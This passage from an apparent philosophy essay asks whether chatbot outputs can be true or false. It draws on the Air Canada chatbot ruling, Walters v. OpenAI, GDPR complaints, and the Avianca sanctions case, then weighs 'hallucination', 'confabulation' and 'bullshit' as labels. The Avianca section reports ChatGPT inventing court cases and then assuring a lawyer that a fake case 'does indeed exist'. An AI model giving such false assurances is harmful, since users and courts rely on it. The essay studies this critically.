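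Moffatt bought the tickets and applied well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but pointed to the linked page, and the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Christopher Rivers (2024) ruled mostly in Moffatt's favour.

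To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently made a representation that was "untrue, inaccurate, or misleading", and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, in his words rather than the airline's, took this to mean in effect that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He answered that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02,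 including interest and fees.

Lawyers largely agree about how far the decision reaches. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on his legal blog, describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to a mailing list about private law, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot may not have been a language model. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind it used, and the conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have written the sentence in advance. That wouldn't affect Rivers' reasoning, which was based on whose website it was and not on how the words got there.

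### False, but not asserted

The chatbot's sentence was a request, asking customers to "kindly do so within 90 days", so strictly speaking it was neither true nor false. But any customer would infer from it that Air Canada paid bereavement refunds after travel, and that was false. This was easy to deal with legally because a representation only has to be misleading. To keep things simple, suppose the chatbot had produced a declarative sentence instead: "You can claim the reduced fare after you have travelled."

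The word "statement" can mean the act of stating something or the thing stated. If it means the act, there can't be a false statement that nobody made. If it means the thing stated, a statement can be false without anyone asserting it. For example, an examiner who prints "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as one of four options isn't telling anybody that it is, but the option is still false, and candidates lose a mark for ticking it.

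The logician Gottlob Frege noticed that a proposition can also appear unasserted inside a longer sentence. Someone might say, "If Air Canada pays refunds after travel, it owes Moffatt several hundred dollars." She hasn't asserted that Air Canada pays refunds after travel, and she may know that it doesn't. If she later learns that it does, she can conclude that it owes Moffatt the money. That inference works only if the proposition she now accepts is the same one she earlier supposed. So a proposition must be able to keep its truth value whether or not anyone asserts it.

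A defender of the strong thesis will object that a person stands behind each of these examples. The examiner understands her four options, even if she asserts none of them. That is fair, but then what the chatbot's sentence lacks is meaning, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny to all such output, and the absence of an assertion does no work in the argument. Stone and Stojnić keep the two matters apart, since they don't assume that a chatbot performs any speech act in producing its true and false sentences. (A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or apologising.)

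*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies J. L. Austin's classification of speech acts to a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to anyone's calendar. The locutionary act is the utterance itself. The illocutionary act is what someone does in making the utterance, which the paper takes to be an assertion that claims knowledge. The perlocutionary act is the effect, in this case getting the user to rely on the claim. If the meeting is at four, the words and their meaning are enough to make the sentence false, so we don't need to settle whether the paper is right about the assertion. Its description of the example assumes an assertion without arguing for one.

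Some speech acts need a speaker. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that chatbots can't apologise, because they lack the moral and linguistic agency that a serious apology requires. If that's right, as it may well be, the words "I'm sorry for the confusion" on a screen aren't an apology, even a defective one. But a customer can still compare "You can claim the reduced fare after you have travelled" with the airline's rules, even if nobody asserted it.

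### Two conditions on asserting

Whether a chatbot asserts anything matters more for the weak thesis, which holds that the output can be false but the model can't have erred or lied. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) give the most precise account of assertion in *AI assertion*. They argue that something can assert only if it produces outputs with descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it.

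A kitchen thermometer illustrates the first condition. Its function is to show the correct temperature, because people made it to do that and would throw it away if it stopped. Butlin and Viebahn think the outputs of a base model have no descriptive function. This makes sense, since pretraining rewards matching the training text even where the text is wrong. Models fine-tuned for "correctness", or for "groundedness" in their sources, may meet the condition, because developers keep the changes that make answers fit the facts or the documents.

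*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) agrees that fine-tuning on people's preferences can give a model functions that involve the world, but adds that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains, by selecting internal states that are about the world. Even if this is correct, it doesn't quite contradict Butlin and Viebahn. An internal state might have the function of tracking something in the world while the output still has only the function of continuing the text, much as a novelist may use an accurate map of London to write fiction.

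Butlin and Viebahn derive the second condition from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. People who assert falsehoods can expect others to blame them, demand a retraction or stop believing them. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that even fine-tuned models don't meet this condition, and so assert nothing.

This condition is harder to apply than it looks. Users press a thumbs-down button, developers may use the ratings in further training, and the model then produces fewer answers of that kind. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. These measures change future output, as sanctions do, but so does recalibrating a thermometer, and nobody thinks that holds the thermometer to account. To be held to account, the chatbot would also seem to need something to lose, or the ability to recognise the complaint as a complaint against it. If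 Butlin and Viebahn have something like this in mind, the condition is demanding, and better feedback buttons would not be enough to meet it.

Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. A chatbot adapts to what users type, but it doesn't reflect on norms and change its behavior accordingly, so on this theory it isn't a proper communicative agent.

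### The company as speaker

Perhaps Moffatt overlooked Air Canada as the speaker. A press secretary who reads out a minister's statement commits the minister to it, and a chatbot might likewise make an assertion for someone else. Butlin and Viebahn discuss how people can use AI systems to generate such proxy assertions. The Air Canada case fits this idea rather well. The airline put the chatbot on its own site to answer questions about its fares, and the chatbot's answer invited customers to complete "our" refund form, where "our" could only mean Air Canada's.

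But perhaps nobody at Air Canada believed what the chatbot told Moffatt, or even knew about it, and the policy on the linked page contradicted it. If the airline asserted both, it contradicted itself on its own website without anyone noticing. Companies can do that, since one department may print a leaflet that another has never read. A general assistant such as ChatGPT, though, may tell one user that a novel is a masterpiece and another that it is dull, and it is harder to believe that OpenAI has asserted both.

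*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects to assigning a chatbot's commitments to its owner. Commitments made in speech hold between particular speakers and hearers. If Bob promises Alice that he will be there at six and doesn't come, she is entitled to complain to Bob, and compensation from his employer doesn't give her what he owed. The paper argues that people can't help describing sophisticated chatbots in terms of such commitments and entitlements, so a gap remains even after the company has accepted responsibility. This is a good reason not to confuse liability with assertion, but the objection is weaker in Moffatt's case, because he wanted a refund and got most of it.

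The Air Canada ruling doesn't show that the airline asserted anything in the philosophers' sense either. Rivers found that the airline had made a representation and hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate. A company can be liable for a misprinted timetable on the same grounds, and hardly anyone would say the company had put the misprint forward as true.

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that in high-stakes matters a chatbot needs a certificate to answer "yes" or "no", meaning grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. If a citizen asks whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption, even a reliable chatbot should answer "Undetermined" unless it has a certificate. That label describes what the chatbot is entitled to say, so "the secretary was corrupt" can still be true or false. Air Canada's linked page could have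 served as a certificate of sorts for the opposite of what its chatbot said. If the airline had changed its policy that morning without updating the page, the chatbot's answer would have been true but would still have lacked such backing.

### Could any model assert?

Some philosophers argue that the obstacle is more basic than sanctions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026), starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. His example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain. The chance of rain on a given day was 71 per cent higher if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. Droughts led people to pray, and droughts there also tended to end in rain, so the correlation doesn't mean that prayer brings rain. We can't tell which explanation is right from the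 figures on prayer and rain alone.

From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Language models learn only what goes with what, so they don't understand causes.
2. To understand what a belief is, one has to understand what causes beliefs and what they cause.
3. So language models don't understand what a belief is.
4. To assert something, one has to intend that an audience come to believe it by recognising that very intention.
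5. So language models can't assert anything.

Tiehen claims that models can't have intentions *about* beliefs, but takes no stand on whether they have intentions at all. He acknowledges that Pearl's claim is controversial and that models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's minds. He attributes their performance to a different mechanism from the one humans use.

The first step is the weakest for the assistants of 2026. Much of their training text describes experiments and their results, and an assistant that edits a program, runs it and gets an error message has data about what happens when something changes, not just about what usually goes together. The fourth step is doubtful too. A suspect who says "You won't believe me, but I was at home" has surely asserted that she was at home, though she has no hope of convincing anyone. Tiehen says that his argument doesn't depend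 on the exact wording of that step, but any replacement must still require thoughts about other minds, and it isn't obvious that a three-year-old who announces that the cat is outside has such thoughts.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes an ethical argument instead. He uses "assertion" for passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a shared inquiry. This requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Respect in a joint project calls for respect in return, because someone who accepts the benefit and gives nothing back is "mooching". If a model had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it some. Almotahari thinks they owe it none, so he concludes that it has none and therefore can't assert.

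His main opponents say none of this makes a difference to the listener. Almotahari quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, given that passengers learn the same thing in the same way. One might call the computer's version "quasi-assertion". Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way from human assertion.

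The second half of the dilemma is less damaging than he suggests. Passengers who hear about a gate change want to reach the right gate, and a different way of acquiring knowledge can get them there. He also argues backwards, from what we owe a model to what the model is like. Someone who isn't sure whether we owe models anything will be just as unsure whether they have discursive respect. But if Almotahari and Tiehen are both right, no chatbot has ever asserted that Air Canada pays refunds after travel, and it is still false that the airline pays them.

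### Said by no one

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by the blogger TsviBT, gives a more practical reason to care about the missing speaker. Two people could publish identical texts after different trains of thought, and TsviBT argues that the difference matters because readers want access to the thinking behind a text. They want to ask follow-up questions, and they want the writer to stake some reputation on each claim so that others can track who is reliable on what.

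They also want to trace claims to their source. In the essay's example, David thinks Alice should be ostracised because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has only one witness. TsviBT describes a sentence written by a language model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". Claims in such text are hard to trace because it tends to give what sounds like a consensus without naming anyone who holds it.

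One reply is that readers often just want to know whether the text matches the world. A comment on the essay refines this with two imaginary posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture and that readers could easily verify. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The second post collects first-person accounts of human rights abuses, gathered by interviewing Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If it turned out that a language model had produced both posts, the number would still refute the conjecture, but the accounts would be worthless.

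The two replies to the loss of a speaker are both right, but about different texts. The veterans' accounts show why testimony matters, but not that generated text lacks a truth value. The invented memories are worthless as evidence largely because they may be false, since the events they describe may never have happened.

A question about bereavement fares falls somewhere between a question about the chatbot's inner life and one about the digits of a number. Moffatt only wanted to know the rules. But a customer can't check an airline's refund policy independently, the way any reader can check digits, because the airline makes the policy. The customer needs to know that the answer comes from somebody who can be held to it. Rivers in effect made Air Canada that somebody after the event, by holding it responsible for the chatbot's answer.

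Philosophers who study testimony have mostly sided with TsviBT on the label. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three reasons in their work for excluding machines: machines don't intend to testify, nobody can assess them as responsible agents, and nobody can trust them in a way that makes betrayal possible. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony", but she accepts that a passenger who learns that the voice is automated keeps her reasons for believing the announcements.

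Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony seems easier for a chatbot to meet. On her view, someone testifies that p if she reasonably intends to convey p, or if her audience can reasonably take her act of communication as conveying it. A chatbot's answer about fares might meet the second condition, but Lackey elsewhere limits testimony to persons. Freiman therefore proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony". It requires that the content be propositional, that no other human be directly involved in generating and delivering it, and that it seem to people like human speech. The first requirement matters most here, because it means that even a category made for machines without intentions requires propositional content.

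### Walters v. OpenAI

An American court soon faced the opposite question to the one Rivers had faced. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. The ABA Journal reports that after repeated requests ChatGPT produced the claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

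According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI first tried to have the case dismissed, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's output didn't amount to publication. The court refused without giving reasons. But on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds. The first was that a reader in Riehl's position could not reasonably have understood the output as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff", which is the Georgia test given in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). OpenAI had repeatedly warned Riehl about errors, he knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses", and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. He worked out within about an hour and a half that the claim was untrue.

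The other two grounds don't depend on how anyone read the output. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages. Eric Goldman, a law professor, writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the case was so weak that other courts can learn only a little from it. He notes that few such claims will be left to bring if warnings are enough to defeat them. Walters's lawyers had anticipated the argument about warnings. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), they compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who prefaces every story with "I don't know if this is true or not".

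The ruling doesn't support the strong thesis, even though the court held that ChatGPT's sentence didn't state facts. Cason's test is about what a particular reader would believe. If it were about truth, the sentence would have had no truth value for Riehl, who knew about the warnings, but would have gained one for a newcomer who had ignored them. Riehl also spent his hour and a half finding out whether the claim was true, and he found that it wasn't, which counts against reading the ruling as support for the thesis.

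Moffatt won and Walters lost, but both decisions depended on whether it was reasonable to believe the chatbot's output, not on what happens inside a chatbot. Rivers thought it reasonable to believe an airline's website about the airline's fares, and he mentions no warning of the kind that Riehl had seen.

### A right to accuracy

A false output can matter under European data protection law even if no reader believes it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In March 2025 noyb filed another complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as having murdered two of his sons. The output mixed the invented crime with his real home town and the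 correct number of children.

Warnings protect a company less here than they did in Georgia. In May 2024 a taskforce of European data protection authorities wrote that telling users about ChatGPT's unreliability was helpful but didn't satisfy the accuracy principle. That makes sense if the law protects the person a sentence describes, because the sentence may harm that person no matter how carefully one reader treats it.

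The complaints also raise the question of what is inaccurate. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a language model's weights contain no personal data, so people's rights to correction apply to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model itself. Other European regulators have been less categorical about the weights. On the Hamburg view, "Holmen killed two of his sons" is false, but the weights that produced it are neither accurate nor inaccurate about Holmen. The law would then separate outputs from weights, as the test with "not" did for the Moon landing.

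### What lawyers' usage proves

If a chatbot's words could be neither true nor false, Air Canada could have denied that its representation was untrue. That wouldn't have been a complete defence, since a misleading representation is enough for liability, but Rivers mentions no such argument. The airline's representative conceded that the words were misleading, and the dispute was about who was responsible for them. OpenAI likewise disputed publication, fault and what Riehl could have believed. Both defendants had a strong incentive to find a defence, yet they don't seem to have argued that a chatbot's output can't be false. This is good evidence that people ordinarily find nothing odd in calling it false. It is better evidence than casual conversation, because legal argument gives people a reason to take back loose talk.

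It is still only evidence about usage. Courts decide the points that the parties raise, and in the Air Canada case an employee represented the airline and the customer had no lawyer. Legal language also serves legal purposes. The law treats companies as persons so that they can own property and pay damages, but that doesn't settle the philosophical question of what a person is.

The strong thesis is also compatible with the Canadian test, which a representation can meet by being untrue, inaccurate *or* misleading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the chatbot's words were strictly meaningless, but that Moffatt naturally read them as though a competent speaker had written them and so formed a false belief about refunds. That is enough to make the words misleading, and Air Canada would owe the same $812.02.

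## Invented court cases: is "hallucination" the right word?

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he took to be "like a super search engine".

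The judge, Castel (2023), describes what happened next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It made some general remarks and gave the conclusion he wanted, but cited no cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT supplied them, though most of the cases didn't exist. On 1 March his colleague Peter LoDuca, who was admitted to practise in that court, signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury and filed it. LoDuca had checked that it read smoothly but hadn't looked at any of the cases.

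Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and failed to find it. The two lawyers still submitted ChatGPT's versions of the opinions in April, with an affidavit that LoDuca swore to without knowing whether it was true. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and got the reply that the case "does indeed exist". He gave the court conflicting accounts of why he had asked. He did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

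Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had good reason to think that *Varghese* didn't exist and avoided confirming it, and LoDuca had made no inquiry. Poor research alone would not have amounted to bad faith, Castel explained. He imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge named as an author of a fake opinion.

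The invented opinions looked authentic at first glance. *Varghese* had a docket number and a panel of three real judges, though one of them belonged to a different court of appeals. On a closer reading it fell apart. It began with a claim for the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese and then turned to Anish Varghese, who had lost his seat on an overbooked flight. Another invention, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. The citations inside *Varghese* went wrong in several ways:

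| What was wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| No such case exists, and a different case appears at that citation. | *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* |
| A real case has that name, but it has a different citation and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy point. | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* |
| The name and citation are right, but the quoted words aren't in the case. | *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* |

These undisputed facts are a problem for the strong thesis that a model's outputs are neither true nor false, because "*Varghese* does indeed exist" seems plainly false. "The court in *Varghese* held that bankruptcy pauses the time limit" is harder to classify, because there is no decision for it to describe. Bertrand Russell would have called it false, since it implies that such a decision exists. P. F. Strawson would have said that the question of its truth doesn't arise, as with "the king of France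 is bald". But if Strawson was right, the sentence also lacks a truth value when a lawyer writes it, because the case is still missing.

The disagreement is about how to describe what ChatGPT did. Castel wrote that it "fabricated" the cases and responded to Schwartz's requests by "making them up". Most people would now say that it hallucinated them.

### From blurry faces to false answers

An earlier use of "hallucination" in computing described something software was designed to do. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published "Hallucinating Faces", about software that turned a small, blurry picture of a face into a sharper one. The picture didn't contain the extra detail, so the software supplied it from what it had learned about other faces. "Face hallucination" became an ordinary name for the task. The result could look convincing but get a particular person's eyes wrong, so it would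 have been unreliable for identifying someone.

In machine translation, "hallucination" came to mean a failure. Katherine Lee and her colleagues used it in 2018 for fluent translations that were unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summarization soon used it similarly, for statements that the source document didn't support.

Chatbots often answer without a source document, and "hallucination" then came to cover statements that are simply false. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 still described hallucinated content as nonsensical or untruthful "in relation to certain sources". But in 2023 the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year, with a new sense for when an AI system produces false information. This history explains why researchers still disagree about whether hallucinations are unfaithful to a source or false about the world. *Varghese*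 counts as a hallucination under the dictionary's definition. It also resembles the sharpened faces, because it has realistic details, such as a docket number that belongs to another case.

### Hallucination as an experience

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception-like experience of something that isn't there. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) judge the word "hallucination" by this definition and conclude that it fails even as a metaphor.

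In the psychological sense, a hallucination is an experience, so no text can be one. If a man hallucinates voices and writes down what he hears, his hearing them is the hallucination, and the written text is only a record of it. Calling the text of *Varghese* a hallucination in this sense would be a real category mistake, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

"ChatGPT hallucinated" is different because its subject is the system. Pantsar and Fabry object that there is no evidence that any chatbot can have perceptual experiences, and they call people and chatbots "categorically different" in this respect. The lack of evidence is a good reason to think the sentence is false in its psychological sense, but an odd reason to call it a category mistake. If evidence about chatbots bears on whether the sentence is true, then the sentence is an ordinary falsehood.

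In any case, they accept that few people who use the word mean it literally. They rely on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor uses something familiar to help us understand something else. "I'm a little rusty today" describes a mind as a machine, and the metaphor works even though people don't rust. So even if "ChatGPT hallucinated" were a category mistake when taken literally, it would be a bad metaphor only if it didn't help anyone understand chatbots.

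Pantsar and Fabry give three reasons why it doesn't. The first is that researchers define hallucination in different ways, so the comparison starts from an unclear concept. But a metaphor doesn't need a precise definition. People understand what a "rusty" skill is without knowing any chemistry, and Pantsar and Fabry themselves find a basic definition of hallucination that most researchers share. They reply that scholars, at least, should prefer precise concepts to everyday ones, and that everyday concepts also vary between people. Still, the metaphor may need only the part that people agree on, that something seems to be there but isn't.

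Their second reason is that chatbots seem to lack perceptual experience. Their third is that hallucination belongs to perception, whereas producing language is a kind of action. This objection is strong for a chatbot that invents court cases, since nothing in the exchange resembles looking or listening. It is weaker for an assistant that describes a photograph and mentions a dog that isn't in it. Pantsar and Fabry discuss only text and say that their points extend, with the necessary changes, to systems that handle images, but this objection would need substantial changes.

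### Confabulation

Some critics of "hallucination" prefer "confabulation". Benj Edwards, a technology journalist, recommended it in 2023. He said that when a person confabulates, the brain convincingly fills a gap in memory without intending to deceive, and that ChatGPT likewise fills in blanks with plausible-sounding words. Gregg Henriques, a psychologist, made a similar proposal in 2024.

This fits *Varghese* better than "hallucination" does. Schwartz asked for a case that would support him, ChatGPT had none to offer, and it made one up, with names, judges and a history. Lisa Bortolotti and Rochelle Cox, whom Pantsar and Fabry quote, add that people who confabulate believe their stories and may stick to them when others object. ChatGPT likewise insisted that *Varghese* existed, but chatbots often apologise and change their answer as soon as a user complains, so its insistence is weak evidence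 of belief.

Pantsar and Fabry think "confabulation" fails for much the same reasons as "hallucination". Researchers use it for several different things. Doctors find it in dementia and in Anton's syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind, and psychologists also find it in young children and in healthy adults explaining their decisions. If the word is limited to memory, as Edwards uses it, it applies to someone who seems to remember an event from her own past that didn't happen, or that resembles a real one only by coincidence. ChatGPT has no such personal past. Pantsar and Fabry add that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and what happens to them, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

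These differences are real, but Edwards himself had said that ChatGPT doesn't work like a human brain and that his word was imperfect. He was comparing only how they fill gaps. A better objection is that the comparison suggests two processes, one that retrieves facts and another that takes over where facts are missing. But the same process, token prediction, could have produced *Varghese* and the two cases from ChatGPT that Schwartz managed to authenticate.

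### Hard and soft bullshit

Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* discusses a 2024 paper of the same name by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. They propose the word "bullshit", which applies equally to the real cases and the invented ones, and take it from Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit". Frankfurt's liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while the bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. What the bullshitter says "need not be false", but he deceives people about what he is up to.

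Hicks, Humphries and Slater drop the last requirement for one kind of bullshit and keep it for another. They define the two kinds roughly as follows:

- Soft bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and without an intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda.
- Hard bullshit is speech or text produced without concern for its truth and with an intention to mislead people about the speaker's agenda.

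"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently claims that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, the paper argues, its design suggests that it aims to sound convincing rather than to be accurate. The paper argues more cautiously for hard bullshit, on the grounds that ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker. We can treat that function as something like an intention to pass as human, which would be an attempt to mislead people about what kind of thing they are talking to.

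On this account a true answer is bullshit if it comes about in the same way as a false one. "Bullshit" therefore can't simply replace "hallucination", which in its AI sense picks out the outputs that have gone wrong. Someone who calls ChatGPT's whole output bullshit still needs another word to distinguish *Varghese* from the two cases that Schwartz authenticated. (The same is true of the claim that every output is a hallucination.)

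Schwartz gave the court a similar description in June 2023, when he declared that ChatGPT had been responding to prompts "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing". Castel doubted his account of when he had realised this, but didn't dispute the description. The idea of bullshit also partly fits LoDuca, who swore that an affidavit was true when he knew nothing about whether it was. He could say in his defence that he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years, which isn't quite the same as not caring about the truth. His claim to need more time because he was on holiday was an ordinary lie, since he knew that he wasn't.

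### Does indifference need somebody to be indifferent?

If ChatGPT isn't an agent, as *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* says, then calling it "indifferent to the truth" has the same fault as saying it is "hallucinating", because both describe a program as though it had a mind. We blame a careless witness because she could have cared about the truth.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater anticipate this. They agree that a rock can't care about anything and isn't a bullshitter, but ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks as if it could be true or false. This explains why the word "bullshitter" seems more natural for ChatGPT than for a rock, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT is indifferent in the way a careless witness is. A horoscope program that picks sentences from a list also produces such text, and many people would happily call its output bullshit without supposing that the program has any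 attitude.

Pantsar and Fabry make the same objection to both kinds of bullshit. They argue that soft bullshit presupposes an agenda and that ChatGPT has none. This seems hasty, because something without an agenda can't mislead anyone about it, so it trivially meets the definition's second condition. The first condition is the problem, if "without concern" means an attitude and not just the lack of one.

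Their objections to hard bullshit are stronger. The definition requires an intention to mislead, and ChatGPT doesn't have one just because users find it convenient to describe it that way. If the intention is OpenAI's, the claim is about the company rather than the chatbot. They also find no evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive people about what ChatGPT is for. A program can imitate human conversation without hiding that it is a program, just as an actor can play a role without hiding that he is acting.

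Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, defines bullshit in a way that doesn't depend on the model having attitudes. A model bullshits if it responds to a request for facts with propositional content that it hasn't first assessed for truth or falsity. Schwartz's request for specific holdings was a request for facts, and ChatGPT evidently produced *Varghese* without any check that would have ruled it out. Fisher argues that a model can bullshit but doesn't have to if it has suitable guardrails. For example, an assistant that looked up every citation in a legal database and left out those it couldn't find could reasonably be said to have assessed whether the cases existed, though it might still misdescribe what they held.

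On this definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how people built it, which suits the assistants of 2026 better than a single verdict on all language models. Further training and search tools don't give these assistants a concern for truth in Frankfurt's sense, but they make "designed to sound convincing rather than to be accurate" a less fair description of them than it was of the ChatGPT of 2023. The definition also doesn't support the strong thesis, since only something with propositional content can count as bullshit.

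### Judging the output instead

As Wyatt (2026) explains in *Output first*, David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan respond to Hicks, Humphries and Slater by arguing that an account of bullshit should consider only the text itself, rather than how it comes about. If they are right, we can call *Varghese* bullshit without settling whether ChatGPT is an agent, just as an examiner can mark an answer wrong without knowing what the student believed.

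Gunkel and Coghlan didn't work out such an account in detail. Wyatt set out to do so in a talk at a philosophy conference in New Zealand in July 2026, using a streamlined version of an account by the philosopher Florian Cova. He concludes that only some of a model's outputs are bullshit, that models only sometimes engage in bullshitting, and that they are bullshitters "in only a rather weak sense".

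Wyatt differs most clearly from Hicks, Humphries and Slater over ordinary correct answers. For them, a correct answer about Neil Armstrong is bullshit if the model produced it without concern for truth. Wyatt wants to judge models by the quality of their outputs, and by that standard the answer seems fine. *Varghese* is a much better candidate for bullshit. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", which he could tell from reading it, without knowing how a language model works.

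An output-based account, though, doesn't help us decide whether to trust a source's next statement. Frankfurt's interest in the speaker was partly practical, because someone who doesn't care about the truth may be right today and wrong tomorrow. Schwartz could have judged the quality of the two cases he authenticated and still learned nothing about whether to trust the next one, because for that he needed to know how ChatGPT produced its answers. The two kinds of account may be useful for different things, one for judging a text and the other for deciding how much to rely on its source. If so, it matters less than it seems which of them captures "bullshit".

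### A technical term like "bug"

A defender of "hallucination" can accept nearly everything its critics say about perception and still use the word, because words often acquire new senses. "This program has a bug" is not a category mistake, because "bug" can mean a fault in a program as well as an insect. "Hallucination" can likewise mean a plausible output that is false or unsupported, and *Varghese* is one.

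This defence succeeds against the charge of a category mistake, and the test with "not" supports it. "The model hallucinated the first case but didn't hallucinate the second" sounds normal, and a clerk with a law library could check whether it was true. In this sense the word applies primarily to outputs. Saying that the model hallucinated just means that it produced a hallucination, much as a press can misprint a page without having any view about what should be on it.

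Someone who holds the strong thesis can't use this defence. If *Varghese* is a hallucination because what it says is false, then outputs can be false. Keeping only the part about unsupported outputs wouldn't help, because whether an output is supported also depends on what it means.

Pantsar and Fabry don't object to borrowed words as such. They explain how chatbots work using software "bugs" and the "self-attention mechanism", a term that comes from human psychology. They also cite Luciano Floridi and Anna Christina Nobre's complaint that AI researchers and brain scientists have borrowed so many of each other's terms that it can cause confusion. AI took "neuron" from brain science, for example, and brain science took "coding" from computing. Their best reason for thinking "hallucination" is worse than "attention" is that people may not notice the metaphor. Most people know that a thermostat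 doesn't want anything, but what goes on inside a chatbot is less obvious to them.

They would rather call the outputs "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These words are accurate and easy to understand, and "non-existent" would also fit *Varghese*. But they also apply to an out-of-date address or an arithmetic mistake. People still use "hallucination" partly because it refers specifically to errors that come with convincing invented detail, which call for a different kind of caution. "Invented" or "made up" would make much the same distinction. Castel used both "fabricated" and "making them up", and his readers had no trouble understanding him.

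Defenders of the weak thesis would object even to "mistake", which Pantsar and Fabry use in their title. Pantsar and Fabry explain the word in terms of what developers want, which includes factually correct answers. In this sense, a chatbot makes a mistake as a clock does when it shows the wrong time. But if developers' aims can justify "mistake", it is hard to see why common usage can't justify "hallucination".

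### Causes and blame

The critics can reply that a correct word may still mislead. "Hallucination" suggests that something has gone wrong inside the system. But Pantsar and Fabry trace most factual errors to content that doesn't fit the general patterns a model has learned, not to faulty hardware or bugs. Someone who sees these errors as signs of a malfunction may expect a repair that leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

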